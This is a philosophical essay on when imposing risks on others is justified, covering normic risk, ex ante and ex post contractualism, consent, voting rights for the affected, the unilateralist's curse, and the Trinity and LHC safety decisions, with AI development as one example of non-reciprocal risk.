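If the shooter with 100,000 revolvers killed the sleeper, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal a place as any other. The death is therefore a normal outcome, and the normic risk is as high as it can be, however many revolvers there are. Making toast carries a lower normic risk, because if it led to a neighbour's death, people would want to know what had gone wrong with the toaster, what had caught fire and why nobody had raised the alarm.

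Smith makes this precise by ranking possible worlds, or ways things could go. The most normal worlds have rank zero, the next most normal have rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds where the act causes it and the most normal worlds where the act takes place. It is zero for Russian roulette and might be seven for making toast. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts for which the abnormality of harm falls below some threshold.

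McCarthy had attributed the difference between Russian roulette and ordinary risks to intention, since the shooter means to endanger his victim and a driver doesn't. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who is offered toast if he plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person with 100,000 revolvers. He only wants toast, but accepting would be almost as bad as playing for fun.

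The three versions of the right lead to different verdicts on the cases so far. Smith discusses only the first three cases, and the last two rows extend his account to the imaginary businesses.

| Act | Risk of death to one person | Infringes a right against any risk? | Infringes a right against risks above 1 in 500,000? | Infringes Smith's normic right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette with one revolver | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
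| Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making toast | One in billions | Yes | No | No |
| Running the plant for a year | 1 in 80 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running the laboratory for a year | 1 in 80 million | Yes | No | Probably not |

Smith's account also removes the incentive to spread a danger over more people. If it would be normal for someone in a group to come to harm, then some particular member is at high normic risk. So pouring poison into a river ordinarily infringes the rights of everyone who uses the water. The plant's smoke is similar, because it kills about 100 people every year and no special explanation is needed for why a particular person was among them.

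An escape from the laboratory would require an explanation, such as a torn filter or an ignored alarm. The laboratory therefore seems closer to the toaster, even though its expected harm is the same as the plant's. But that depends on how we describe the laboratory's work, and Smith accepts that hard cases need a more principled way of describing acts. If researchers breed thousands of random variants of a virus, it may be normal for one to be unusually dangerous. It may also be normal for somebody to make a mistake over decades of night shifts.

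The account has a similar result for the river if a high fence and penalties for trespassing normally keep people away from the water. The poison could then harm only people who had climbed the fence, so the normic risk would be low. But with enough people living downstream, the chance that it harms someone could still be about 63%. Smith accepts that pouring the chemical into the river might then be morally better than dumping it in the pond, though he recognises that some people will find this unbelievable. He suggests that they stop trying to derive their view from a right against risk alone.

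They could also appeal to expected harm, though Smith does not think it can replace the right. With enough revolvers, Russian roulette has less expected harm than making toast, but it is still wrong. If they used both ideas, the right would explain the complaint of a sleeper who was in hardly any danger. The main objection to the laboratory would then be its 100 expected deaths a year, even if running it infringes nobody's right.

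## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

The laboratory's 100 expected deaths a year are the sum of 8 billion individual risks, each 1 in 80 million. Cost-benefit analysis works with such sums and approves an activity if its total gains exceed its total losses. Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies in 1981 to choose the rules with the greatest net benefit to society, and Bill Clinton and Barack Obama later reaffirmed that approach (Morgan-Knapp, *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, 2015).

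Keating objects in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that this treats a whole society like one person. Someone may sensibly accept a risk to her health for a higher income, because she gets both. The case is different if she gets the risk and somebody else gets the income.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed an alternative, called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains the two rules that determine whether a rejection is reasonable. First, people may object only to what a principle does to a single person, so they can't combine their complaints. Second, nobody may reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone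 else.

These rules explain why one should save a man's life even if billions of viewers then miss the climax of the World Cup final. His complaint is much stronger than any one viewer's. The test depends on the reasons anyone in his position would have, not on whether he actually agrees.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

In the World Cup case, everyone knows that the man will die without help. Contractualists disagree about how strong a person's complaint is when an act only risks killing them. On the ex ante view, everyone at risk has a complaint, but its strength is the harm discounted by its probability. On the ex post view, whoever ends up suffering the harm has a complaint at full strength, even if nobody can identify that person in advance.

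Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with cases in which a virus will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines these into a choice between three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
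| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 known children die | Death | Death |

A child has a weaker complaint against a 0.1% risk of death (vaccine 2) than against a paralysed leg (vaccine 1), and the strongest complaint against certain death (vaccine 3). So Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is the best, because vaccine 2 is practically certain to fail for at least one of a million children.

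Frick argues for his view by considering one child at a time. Suppose Ann's life would be worth 10 to her in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she died. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Choosing vaccine 1 would therefore leave a million children with a paralysed leg, against the interests of each of them. If a child died after receiving vaccine 2, the doctors could tell the parents that it had been the best choice for that child, given what anyone knew.

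Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose tests show that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 children, but the computer crashes before anyone reads their names. Each child then has a 0.1% chance of being among them, as with vaccine 2, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If a technician recovers the file, the view forbids it, although nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

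In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass. The heavy glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently scar the people inside and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, one should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury, which is the kind of trade contractualism was supposed to rule out.

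Frick can't easily reply that it is already settled who is in the ordinary box, because it was also settled which children vaccine 3 would fail, and by probability he means what people have reason to believe. His view could also reward ignorance, since a company might find its product easier to justify if it never studied who was most vulnerable to it. Frick limits this problem by excusing ignorance only where finding out would cost more than people should have to spend.

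The ex ante view can also favour one known person over many unknown ones. Suppose a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average. But no single miner's claim to a smaller risk is as strong as Jones's claim to escape certain death, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that beyond some number, contractualists need another principle that takes the total loss of life into account. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism fits many cases of preventive medicine but may not fit all our moral intuitions.

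### Risks taken for someone else's benefit

In the vaccine cases, the children who bear the risk also get the benefit, and they were already in mortal danger. A risk externality, by contrast, adds to the danger people face, often for someone else's benefit.

Endörfer's example is air travel. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly themselves. Each has a lifetime risk of one in a million of a severe injury from falling debris. On the ex ante view, they can't reasonably object, because such a small risk is a lighter burden than having to give up flying. On the ex post view they can, because we should expect about ten of them to suffer a severe injury, which is worse than having to give up flying. (Endörfer thinks that compensation can remove this objection if it makes up for the injury.)

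Frick's argument about Ann doesn't support the permissive verdict in this case. Someone justifying air travel to an injured farmer could say only that his risk was small and that other people had more to lose, not that air travel had been in his interest. That justification follows the contractualist rule of comparing individuals, but the farmer has much less reason to accept it than Ann's parents have to accept what the doctors tell them.

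The same comparison of complaints would let the laboratory open even if only its owner benefits, since her 50 million dollars a year far outweighs any one person's 12.5 cents. It would also permit the plant if the smoke spread evenly over the world. As when rights apply only above a minimum probability, an owner can strengthen her case by spreading a danger over more people.

The ex post view is stricter about the plant, whose smoke is practically certain to kill someone every year, but its implications for the laboratory are less clear. Endörfer thinks victims can veto an activity only if the harm is foreseeable, which he defines in two ways. Under the first definition, each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*. Under the second, the probability that at least one person suffers the harm is close to one. These definitions roughly agree when the risks are independent, but the laboratory's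 harm is foreseeable only under the first. Each person's risk is 100 times 1/*n*, yet the probability that anyone dies is only 1 in 100,000 a year.

The second definition seems closer to the idea behind the ex post view, since nobody can have a victim's complaint unless there will be a victim. Below the threshold, ex post contractualists may discount complaints, though they disagree about how. If they multiply the complaint by the probability that anyone dies, it equals a complaint about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which is worth 100 dollars at the earlier valuation. That is 800 times the ex ante complaint, but far less than the owner's 50 million. Under the ex post view, the plant would then have to close and the laboratory could open, which is also the result that a threshold for the chance of harming anyone could give.

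However, contractualists judge general principles, and a principle that permits one such laboratory permits others. A thousand of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one accident in a century and a 99% chance over five centuries. At that point harm is foreseeable, so the veto applies again. The ex post verdict therefore depends on how many laboratories the principle covers and for how long.

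Now suppose the laboratory produces a vaccine that prevents 1,000 deaths a year, spread evenly over the world. The vaccine lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 8 million, and the laboratory raises it by 1 in 80 million. Everyone's prospects are better with the laboratory, so Frick's argument about Ann applies. The ex post view permits the laboratory too, because the people who would die without the vaccine have complaints at least as strong as those of accident victims. Endörfer makes a similar point about ambulances, which may ignore traffic rules if obeying them would cause more deaths.

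The two views disagree if the vaccine only makes everyone's colds slightly milder. Suppose this is worth 1.25 dollars a year to each person, and a charity runs the laboratory without profit. Everyone still gains ex ante, because the risk costs each person only 12.5 cents. But on the ex post view, with the same discount, a complaint worth 100 dollars outweighs one worth 1.25 dollars, so the laboratory has to close. Oddly, this version of the view would permit a laboratory that enriches one person but forbid one that benefits everybody.

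Morgan-Knapp uses a different ex ante test. He would let people reject any activity from which they can expect to lose, instead of comparing the strongest complaints. On its own, this test would forbid too much. The Amish, for example, could reject air travel because they don't fly but planes could still fall on them. He would therefore require those who run an activity to make it safer, or to share its benefits, until nobody can expect to lose. A tax on air travel could pay for Amish schools or medical care.

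The table compares these tests with cost-benefit analysis. In the fourth row, the vaccine prevents 1,000 deaths a year in a country of 80 million people.

| Activity | Cost-benefit analysis | Ex ante, strongest complaint | Ex ante, Morgan-Knapp's rule | Ex post, discounted below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, profit for the owner | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Laboratory, profit for the owner | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
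| Laboratory, life-saving vaccine for everyone | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Laboratory, life-saving vaccine for one country | Permits | Permits | Permits if other countries get a share | Permits |
| Charity laboratory, milder colds for everyone | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

Comparing the strongest ex ante complaints permits everything in the table, which is a good reason not to use it for risk externalities. Morgan-Knapp's rule seems the most suitable. Like cost-benefit analysis, it prohibits both businesses that benefit only their owners, but it also requires the country with the vaccine to share the gains with people who would otherwise bear the risk without benefiting.

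### Risks that people impose on one another

Drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk, yet most people find this acceptable. The legal scholar George Fletcher offered an explanation in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), which Morgan-Knapp calls the pioneering work on systems of mutually beneficial risk. Fletcher argued that people should receive damages for injuries from non-reciprocal risks, which are greater than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither owes the other damages for a collision unless someone was at fault. But a pilot endangers people on the ground far more than they endanger him, so if he crashes into a house, he owes damages even if he flew carefully.

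An activity can be unacceptable even if everyone bears an equal risk. If two neighbours each kept a deadly virus at home for fun, they would impose equal risks on each other, but both would be safer if neither did. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson therefore also considers benefits. He thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a social practice of risk-taking that persistently seeks justice and works to her advantage, and if she uses those advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits.

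Most drivers meet this criterion easily, because they use the roads, gain from them and can vote for the people who set speed limits. Morgan-Knapp uses the Amish, who don't meet it easily, to criticise Hansson's choice of what to count as one practice. Hansson rejects judging each risk separately, because some people gain nothing from the products that expose them to a particular chemical. He also rejects judging the whole economy at once, because no regulator could do it. He settles on sectors such as transport or health care, but Morgan-Knapp replies that even a whole sector can leave some people worse off. Morgan-Knapp also finds the criterion's reference to justice unhelpful, because the criterion was supposed to tell us when a risk is unjust.

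The criterion fits drivers much better than it fits a small group of AI developers who endanger everyone. The developers may impose roughly equal risks on one another, but a nurse or a farmer imposes no comparable risk on them. If the danger from AI is serious, it is therefore non-reciprocal in Fletcher's sense.

Whether AI development meets Hansson's criterion depends partly on how broadly the sector is defined. Almost everyone gains from computing as a whole, but it is less clear that everyone gains from the development of the most capable AI systems. Using these systems is also weak evidence that someone accepts the danger, because she would be no safer if she stopped. People outside the companies have little influence over the risk, although they could probably have more without losing the benefits, for example through a licensing authority like the ones for nuclear plants.

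### What people lose when a technology is forgone

Developers can reply that people are also in danger without the technology, and did not consent to that danger either. If a government closes the laboratory with the life-saving vaccine, 1,000 more people will die of the disease each year, and many of them would gladly have accepted the risk of an accident. Slowing down AI could delay new medicines or leave people in poverty for longer. Past technologies have reduced disease and poverty so much that refusing every dangerous one would probably have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

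Contractualists hold that these people can have a very strong complaint against prohibition. Someone who will die this year without a new drug has a much stronger ex ante complaint than someone with a 1 in 80 million risk. If only the strongest complaint counted, her treatment would be justified even if it led to 100 expected deaths among strangers, which few people would accept. The reply is more convincing if the number of lives also counts. Delaying the laboratory's vaccine by ten years would result in 10,000 deaths and prevent only 1,000 expected deaths from accidents.

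This calculation treats failing to remove a danger as equivalent to creating one. Keating argues that harms and benefits should be treated differently because serious injuries take away abilities that people need whatever they want from life, while most benefits help only people with particular aims. For example, extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to an elite tennis player but of little use to a law professor. He concludes that avoiding harm has priority, and that only gains of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. This is a good objection to risking lives for profit or convenience, but it does not apply to the vaccine, because people who die of a disease lose the same abilities as people who die in an accident.

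Causing a death is still different from failing to prevent one. A company that decides not to work on malaria does not wrong malaria patients as it would by releasing a new disease in their village. And a surgeon who has saved a hundred patients may not kill one. So the lives a developer saves do not entitle it to endanger other people, although it can tell those whose own risk falls that they are safer overall.

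The difference seems less important for governments. A government that bans a vaccine stops somebody else from helping, which is worse than failing to help. It also has a duty to protect its citizens from both disease and accidents. The reply is therefore more persuasive as a reason for a government to permit a technology than as a defence of a company that goes ahead on its own.

The benefits of a technology also don't justify more danger than is needed to get them. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit could be achieved with a lower one. The vaccine is worth 10 billion dollars a year, so the laboratory could easily pay 100 million for the containment system that halves the risk. But safety measures can lead to more deaths if they take time. If installing the system delayed the vaccine by a year, the disease would kill 1,000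 people and the delay would prevent 100 expected deaths from accidents, a net loss of 900 lives. The system would then save 50 expected lives a year, so it would take 18 years to make up for the delay.

### Precaution when the probability is unknown

Defenders of the Precautionary Principle want regulators to be more cautious than cost-benefit analysis recommends, but they often don't explain how much more. Morgan-Knapp argues that regulators should be cautious enough that nobody can expect to lose. He gives the example of gas wells, where a cheaper casing is more likely to leak into the groundwater. In a cost-benefit analysis, the savings to the company, its investors and its customers are weighed against the danger to the neighbours. Under his rule, those savings can't offset the danger unless the neighbours receive some of them, so the wells will usually have to be safer.

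American law also has standards that are usually stricter than cost-benefit analysis, and Keating describes two. The standard for pesticide residues on food requires reasonable certainty that no harm will result, whatever that costs. Other laws require reducing a risk as far as is feasible, meaning as far as possible without threatening the long-term survival of the activity that creates it.

These standards could be more lenient than cost-benefit analysis, which would close the profit-making laboratory. In any given year, the laboratory is 99.999% certain to harm nobody, which could count as reasonable certainty. The feasibility standard would not require the containment system, because the owner would have to pay 100 million dollars a year from an income of 50 million.

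Morgan-Knapp's rule is stricter, but it still requires someone to estimate the risk. In the earlier laboratory example, the life-saving vaccine is worth 1.25 dollars a year to each person. If the yearly probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000, the risk costs each person 12.5 cents. At 1 in 10,000 it costs them 1.25 dollars, which cancels the benefit, and at 1 in 1,000 it costs them 12.50 dollars. If experts can't tell which of these probabilities is right, they don't know whether everyone gains or everyone loses.

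A contractualist could argue that the owner has to justify the risk to other people, so she should use an estimate they have no good reason to reject rather than her own best guess. If credible estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, she would have to improve the laboratory or gather more evidence until others could expect to gain even on the higher estimates. This would give her a reason to investigate the danger. But a strict version of the rule could block almost any new technology, because for most of them some credible expert will predict a disaster. People who need the vaccine could ask for the same caution on their behalf, since the number who would die without it may be just as uncertain.

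## Consent and the authority to decide for everyone

A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery, but if the patient has agreed, the same operation is ordinary medicine. *Consent and Normativity* calls it a nearly universal view that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible. If everyone in the world agreed to the laboratory's risk, its owner would hardly need to show that each person benefits.

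### What consent does for a patient

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid only if she understands the main risks, chooses freely and is capable of deciding. She may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, and may change her mind after agreeing. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if he will die without it.

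Philosophers disagree about what justifies this veto. It protects patients from careless doctors and overzealous researchers, and patients usually know best what is good for them. But some patients refuse a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and doctors still may not force it on them. The veto therefore can't rest only on the patient's welfare or on the quality of her reasoning.

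If a guide proposes a dangerous ridge, a climber can ask about it, compare it with an easier route and turn back. Her consent covers that ridge and not a worse one, and it does not bind the people who may have to rescue her. She also gets the climb in return for taking the risk.

### Eight billion vetoes

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. In Häggström's view, the release might endanger 8 billion people, and Altman had asked few or none of them.

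Asking for consent is easy in a taxi, and a refusal loses only five minutes. Suppose the laboratory's owner wrote to everyone in the world and 99.9999% of them agreed. About 8,000 people would still refuse, and if each refusal were binding, as a patient's is, the laboratory would have to stay closed. Each refusal would then block a vaccine for everyone, unlike a patient's refusal of surgery, which stops only her own operation. The owner could not exempt the people who refused from the risk, because nobody can keep a pandemic away from chosen individuals. About a quarter of the letter's recipients would also be children too young to give valid consent.

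Requiring everyone's consent to everyday risks leads back to the paralysis problem, because a driver, for example, would need permission from every pedestrian on her route. Steigleder cites Samuel Scheffler's *The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity* (1985), among other works, on this problem. Häggström cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. So either one person can stop a project that affects millions, or some people face a danger they never accepted.

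This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent to every risk, but it doesn't show that consent stops mattering once enough people are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody expects a government to get each citizen's consent before changing traffic rules, although the change may affect more lives than any surgeon does. It suggests that the need for consent grows with the risk, the effect on people's lives and the controversy over the values involved, and is greater if the person in charge is unsupervised or has a conflict of interest. By these criteria, an unlicensed pathogen laboratory needs consent more than a traffic department does. So does an AI company racing its rivals, if the danger is as large as Häggström thinks.

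The same entry describes a case in which asking individuals for consent would achieve little. The main danger in research on anonymised health records is a data leak, and few patients can judge how likely one is. The entry instead recommends legal and technical safeguards, with a democratic decision about the remaining risk. This looks like a better model for laboratory research than individual consent.

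People also receive a consent form only after someone else has chosen the project, the site and the safety equipment. If the public could only accept or reject the laboratory, it could not ask for better air filters or a different way of making the vaccine. Many people might trade a veto for some influence over the design.

Finally, the owner could not tell people the odds, because she doesn't know them. People could still consent, as patients do when they try new drugs whose side effects are partly unknown. But she would have to admit her uncertainty instead of presenting her best guess as fact.

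### Tacit, hypothetical and representative consent

So far, consent has meant actual consent, where people say yes. Philosophers have also proposed weaker forms that don't require asking all 8 billion people.

Consent is tacit if someone shows agreement without stating it, as when a patient sees the needle and silently holds out her arm. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government even by travelling on its roads. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying there, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. To consent tacitly to a worldwide risk, people would have to know about it, have an acceptable way to refuse it and understand that silence counts as a yes. Technicians in a laboratory whose work could start a pandemic might meet these conditions,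 since they can look for other work, but the rest of the world can't, because a pandemic could reach them anywhere.

Hypothetical consent is the consent someone would give if asked. Doctors may operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would presumably want them to. Justifying a worldwide risk this way requires an argument that everyone would accept it, but doesn't require asking anyone. The laboratory with the life-saving vaccine might pass this test, since it lowers everyone's risk of death.

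The usual objection to relying on hypothetical consent comes from Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks such objections fail. He separates two concerns about autonomy, sovereignty (roughly, having the last word about one's own life) and nonalienation (roughly, living in keeping with one's deepest commitments). What an unconscious patient would have chosen is clearly relevant to nonalienation, but it can't give her the last word. A surgeon may not rely on what a patient would choose if she is awake and able to answer. The same limit applies to most people exposed to the laboratory's risk, since they are able to answer too.

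People would also accept different levels of risk. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Someone else might refuse anything above one in a million. Häggström also warns against applying the number to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

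With representative consent, voters choose a government, and the government accepts risks on their behalf. Countries already decide about power stations and vaccination programmes this way, and it seems to be the only form of consent that could work for millions of people. It requires a representative whom the people bearing the risk can question and remove. Even then, people can't delegate every decision. Democracies don't let citizens sign away their right to vote, and permission to risk extinction may be similar, because after an extinction nobody would be left to vote the government out.

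### Who should have a vote

Suppose the laboratory's home country has 80 million people, all of them vote, and 60% approve of the laboratory. Those 48 million supporters are 0.6% of the people at risk. The government has authority to accept a danger for its own citizens, including the 32 million who voted no. But 99% of the people at risk live in other countries, and none of them has authorised this government to accept any danger on their behalf.

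Governments have partly solved the problem of consent for dangers that cross one border. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country that plans a nuclear power station, or another project likely to do significant environmental damage abroad, to notify and consult the countries affected. It must give their citizens the same opportunity to comment as its own, but the affected countries cannot veto the project. If the same rule applied to a laboratory whose accident could reach every country, the host country would have to consult all the others.

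According to the all-affected principle, which Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970), everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This would give foreigners a voice in decisions about the laboratory, but it seems too broad as a general principle. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

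Supporters can reply that the suitors had no right to marry her, whereas people plausibly have some right not to be put in mortal danger. This suggests a narrower principle that covers only serious threats to people's basic interests, which would exclude the suitors but include people whom a pandemic could kill.

Another objection is that nobody can tell who is affected until the decision is made. If a council is choosing a town for a new airport, which towns suffer depends on its choice. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone who could possibly be affected, which would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything. That is absurd for an airport but much less absurd for the laboratory, because everyone is exposed if it opens and everyone goes without its vaccine if it doesn't.

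Equal votes may also be unfair if people have unequal stakes. A patient who will die without the vaccine has more to lose than someone with a 1 in 80 million risk from an accident. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Someone would then have to measure the stakes, which for the laboratory means estimating the same uncertain probability.

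The strongest objection is probably the practical one that the world has no common electorate. In the United Nations General Assembly, India's 1.4 billion people have one vote and so do Tuvalu's roughly 10,000, and many delegates represent governments that were not freely elected. An assembly chosen by lottery would be more representative. Of 1,000 members, about 175 would come from India and 42 from the United States. A smaller version, the 2021 Global Assembly, brought together 100 people to discuss climate change before the United Nations conference in Glasgow, but no government had to follow its recommendations.

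### When one actor is enough

Without a common authority, anyone with the means can make the decision for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the result in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several actors can each do something alone, the one who is most optimistic about it tends to decide the outcome, and that optimism is often mistaken.

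Suppose five laboratories can each release a technology that is harmful. All of them want to do good, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With 20 laboratories, it would be 88%. To reduce the chance of release to 10% with five laboratories, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%.

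A different decision rule would also help. The table also includes the opposite mistake, in which the technology is safe but each laboratory has a 10% chance of judging it harmful.

| Who must agree before release | Chance of releasing a harmful technology | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

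The last row shows the veto problem again. If everyone must agree, the most pessimistic actor decides, and that actor may also be mistaken. In this example, a majority vote does well at both blocking harmful technologies and allowing safe ones, but requiring unanimity would make sense if releasing a harmful technology were far worse than blocking a safe one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors give weight to what the others think before acting alone. The actors could discuss the evidence and decide together, or defer to an institution. An actor who can't contact the others could still ask why none of them has gone ahead. This is good advice if the actors' errors are independent. If all five laboratories relied on the same study, they would all be wrong if it was faulty, and the chance of release would be 10% under every rule.

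In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same thing and the harm comes from a mistake, whereas the free-driver problem in geoengineering arises because countries want different things. A vote among the five laboratories would prevent many such mistakes, but it still wouldn't give the public a say.

### Two decisions by physicists

Physicists have twice had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the world, first during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe examined the idea and thought it extremely unlikely.

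Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. But they ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström takes this as evidence that the people in charge of the Trinity test, held in New Mexico in July 1945, did not know it was safe. The document is dated August 1946, however, so it is a less direct guide to what they knew. They must have relied on earlier calculations.

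Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that the physicists had been willing to go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe later rejected the figure and said that ignition was impossible.

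The army ran the project in secret under General Leslie Groves, and Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the bomb. They consulted the project's own physicists, but outsiders had no chance to check the calculation, and people who lived near the test site got no warning even of the radioactive fallout. The war explains the secrecy, but the people who bore the risk still had no part in the decision.

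The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, received much more open scrutiny. Some critics feared that its collisions could create tiny black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. In the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, John Ellis and four other physicists relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, which hit the Earth with energies at least as high as the collider's. By their calculation, the Earth has already survived cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 collider programmes.

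This argument has a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars in a companion study, since these stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Such stars have survived for a very long time, so any such black holes must be harmless.

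Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out a more general difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010): a safety argument may itself contain an error. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. For 8 billion people, that is 800 expected deaths. Several independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail.

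Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, so they had an interest in the collider. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN endorsed their conclusions. CERN and its council had the authority to decide whether to run the collider. The council represented 20 European countries with about 7% of the world's people. Opponents could read the reviews, publish objections and sue. They sued in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost.

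This openness gave outsiders a chance to find mistakes, which they did not have in 1945, but most of them still had no say in the decision. That seems acceptable if the risk was negligible, just as a nurse need not explain every remote danger of a blood test. But the physicists who judged the risk negligible belonged to the profession that wanted the experiment, which would be a serious weakness for a more dangerous project.

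### Democratising the study of risk

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a similar complaint about the researchers who study human extinction. Most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their research. Cremer and Kemp object that the field's most influential ideas reflect values that few people share. For example, Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

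Such definitions can influence policy. Someone who thinks humanity must reach technological maturity will look for safer ways to build dangerous technologies and is less likely to consider stopping. An earlier version of the same work, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), quotes Ord's hope that once humanity is safe, "we will have time to think", and asks who "we" are. People who disagree about what makes a good future will also disagree about which dangers are worth accepting to reach it.

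Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them. They argue that humanity's survival is a common project, so nobody should be excluded from these decisions without a compelling argument. They also expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than a small group of similar experts. They think voters would block extreme responses. For example, they consider it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a very slightly higher chance of a high-tech utopia among the galaxies.

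The claim about mistakes is less certain than the others. A standard argument for majority rule is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. Democracy therefore improves judgement only if people are better than chance at the question and don't all share the same error.

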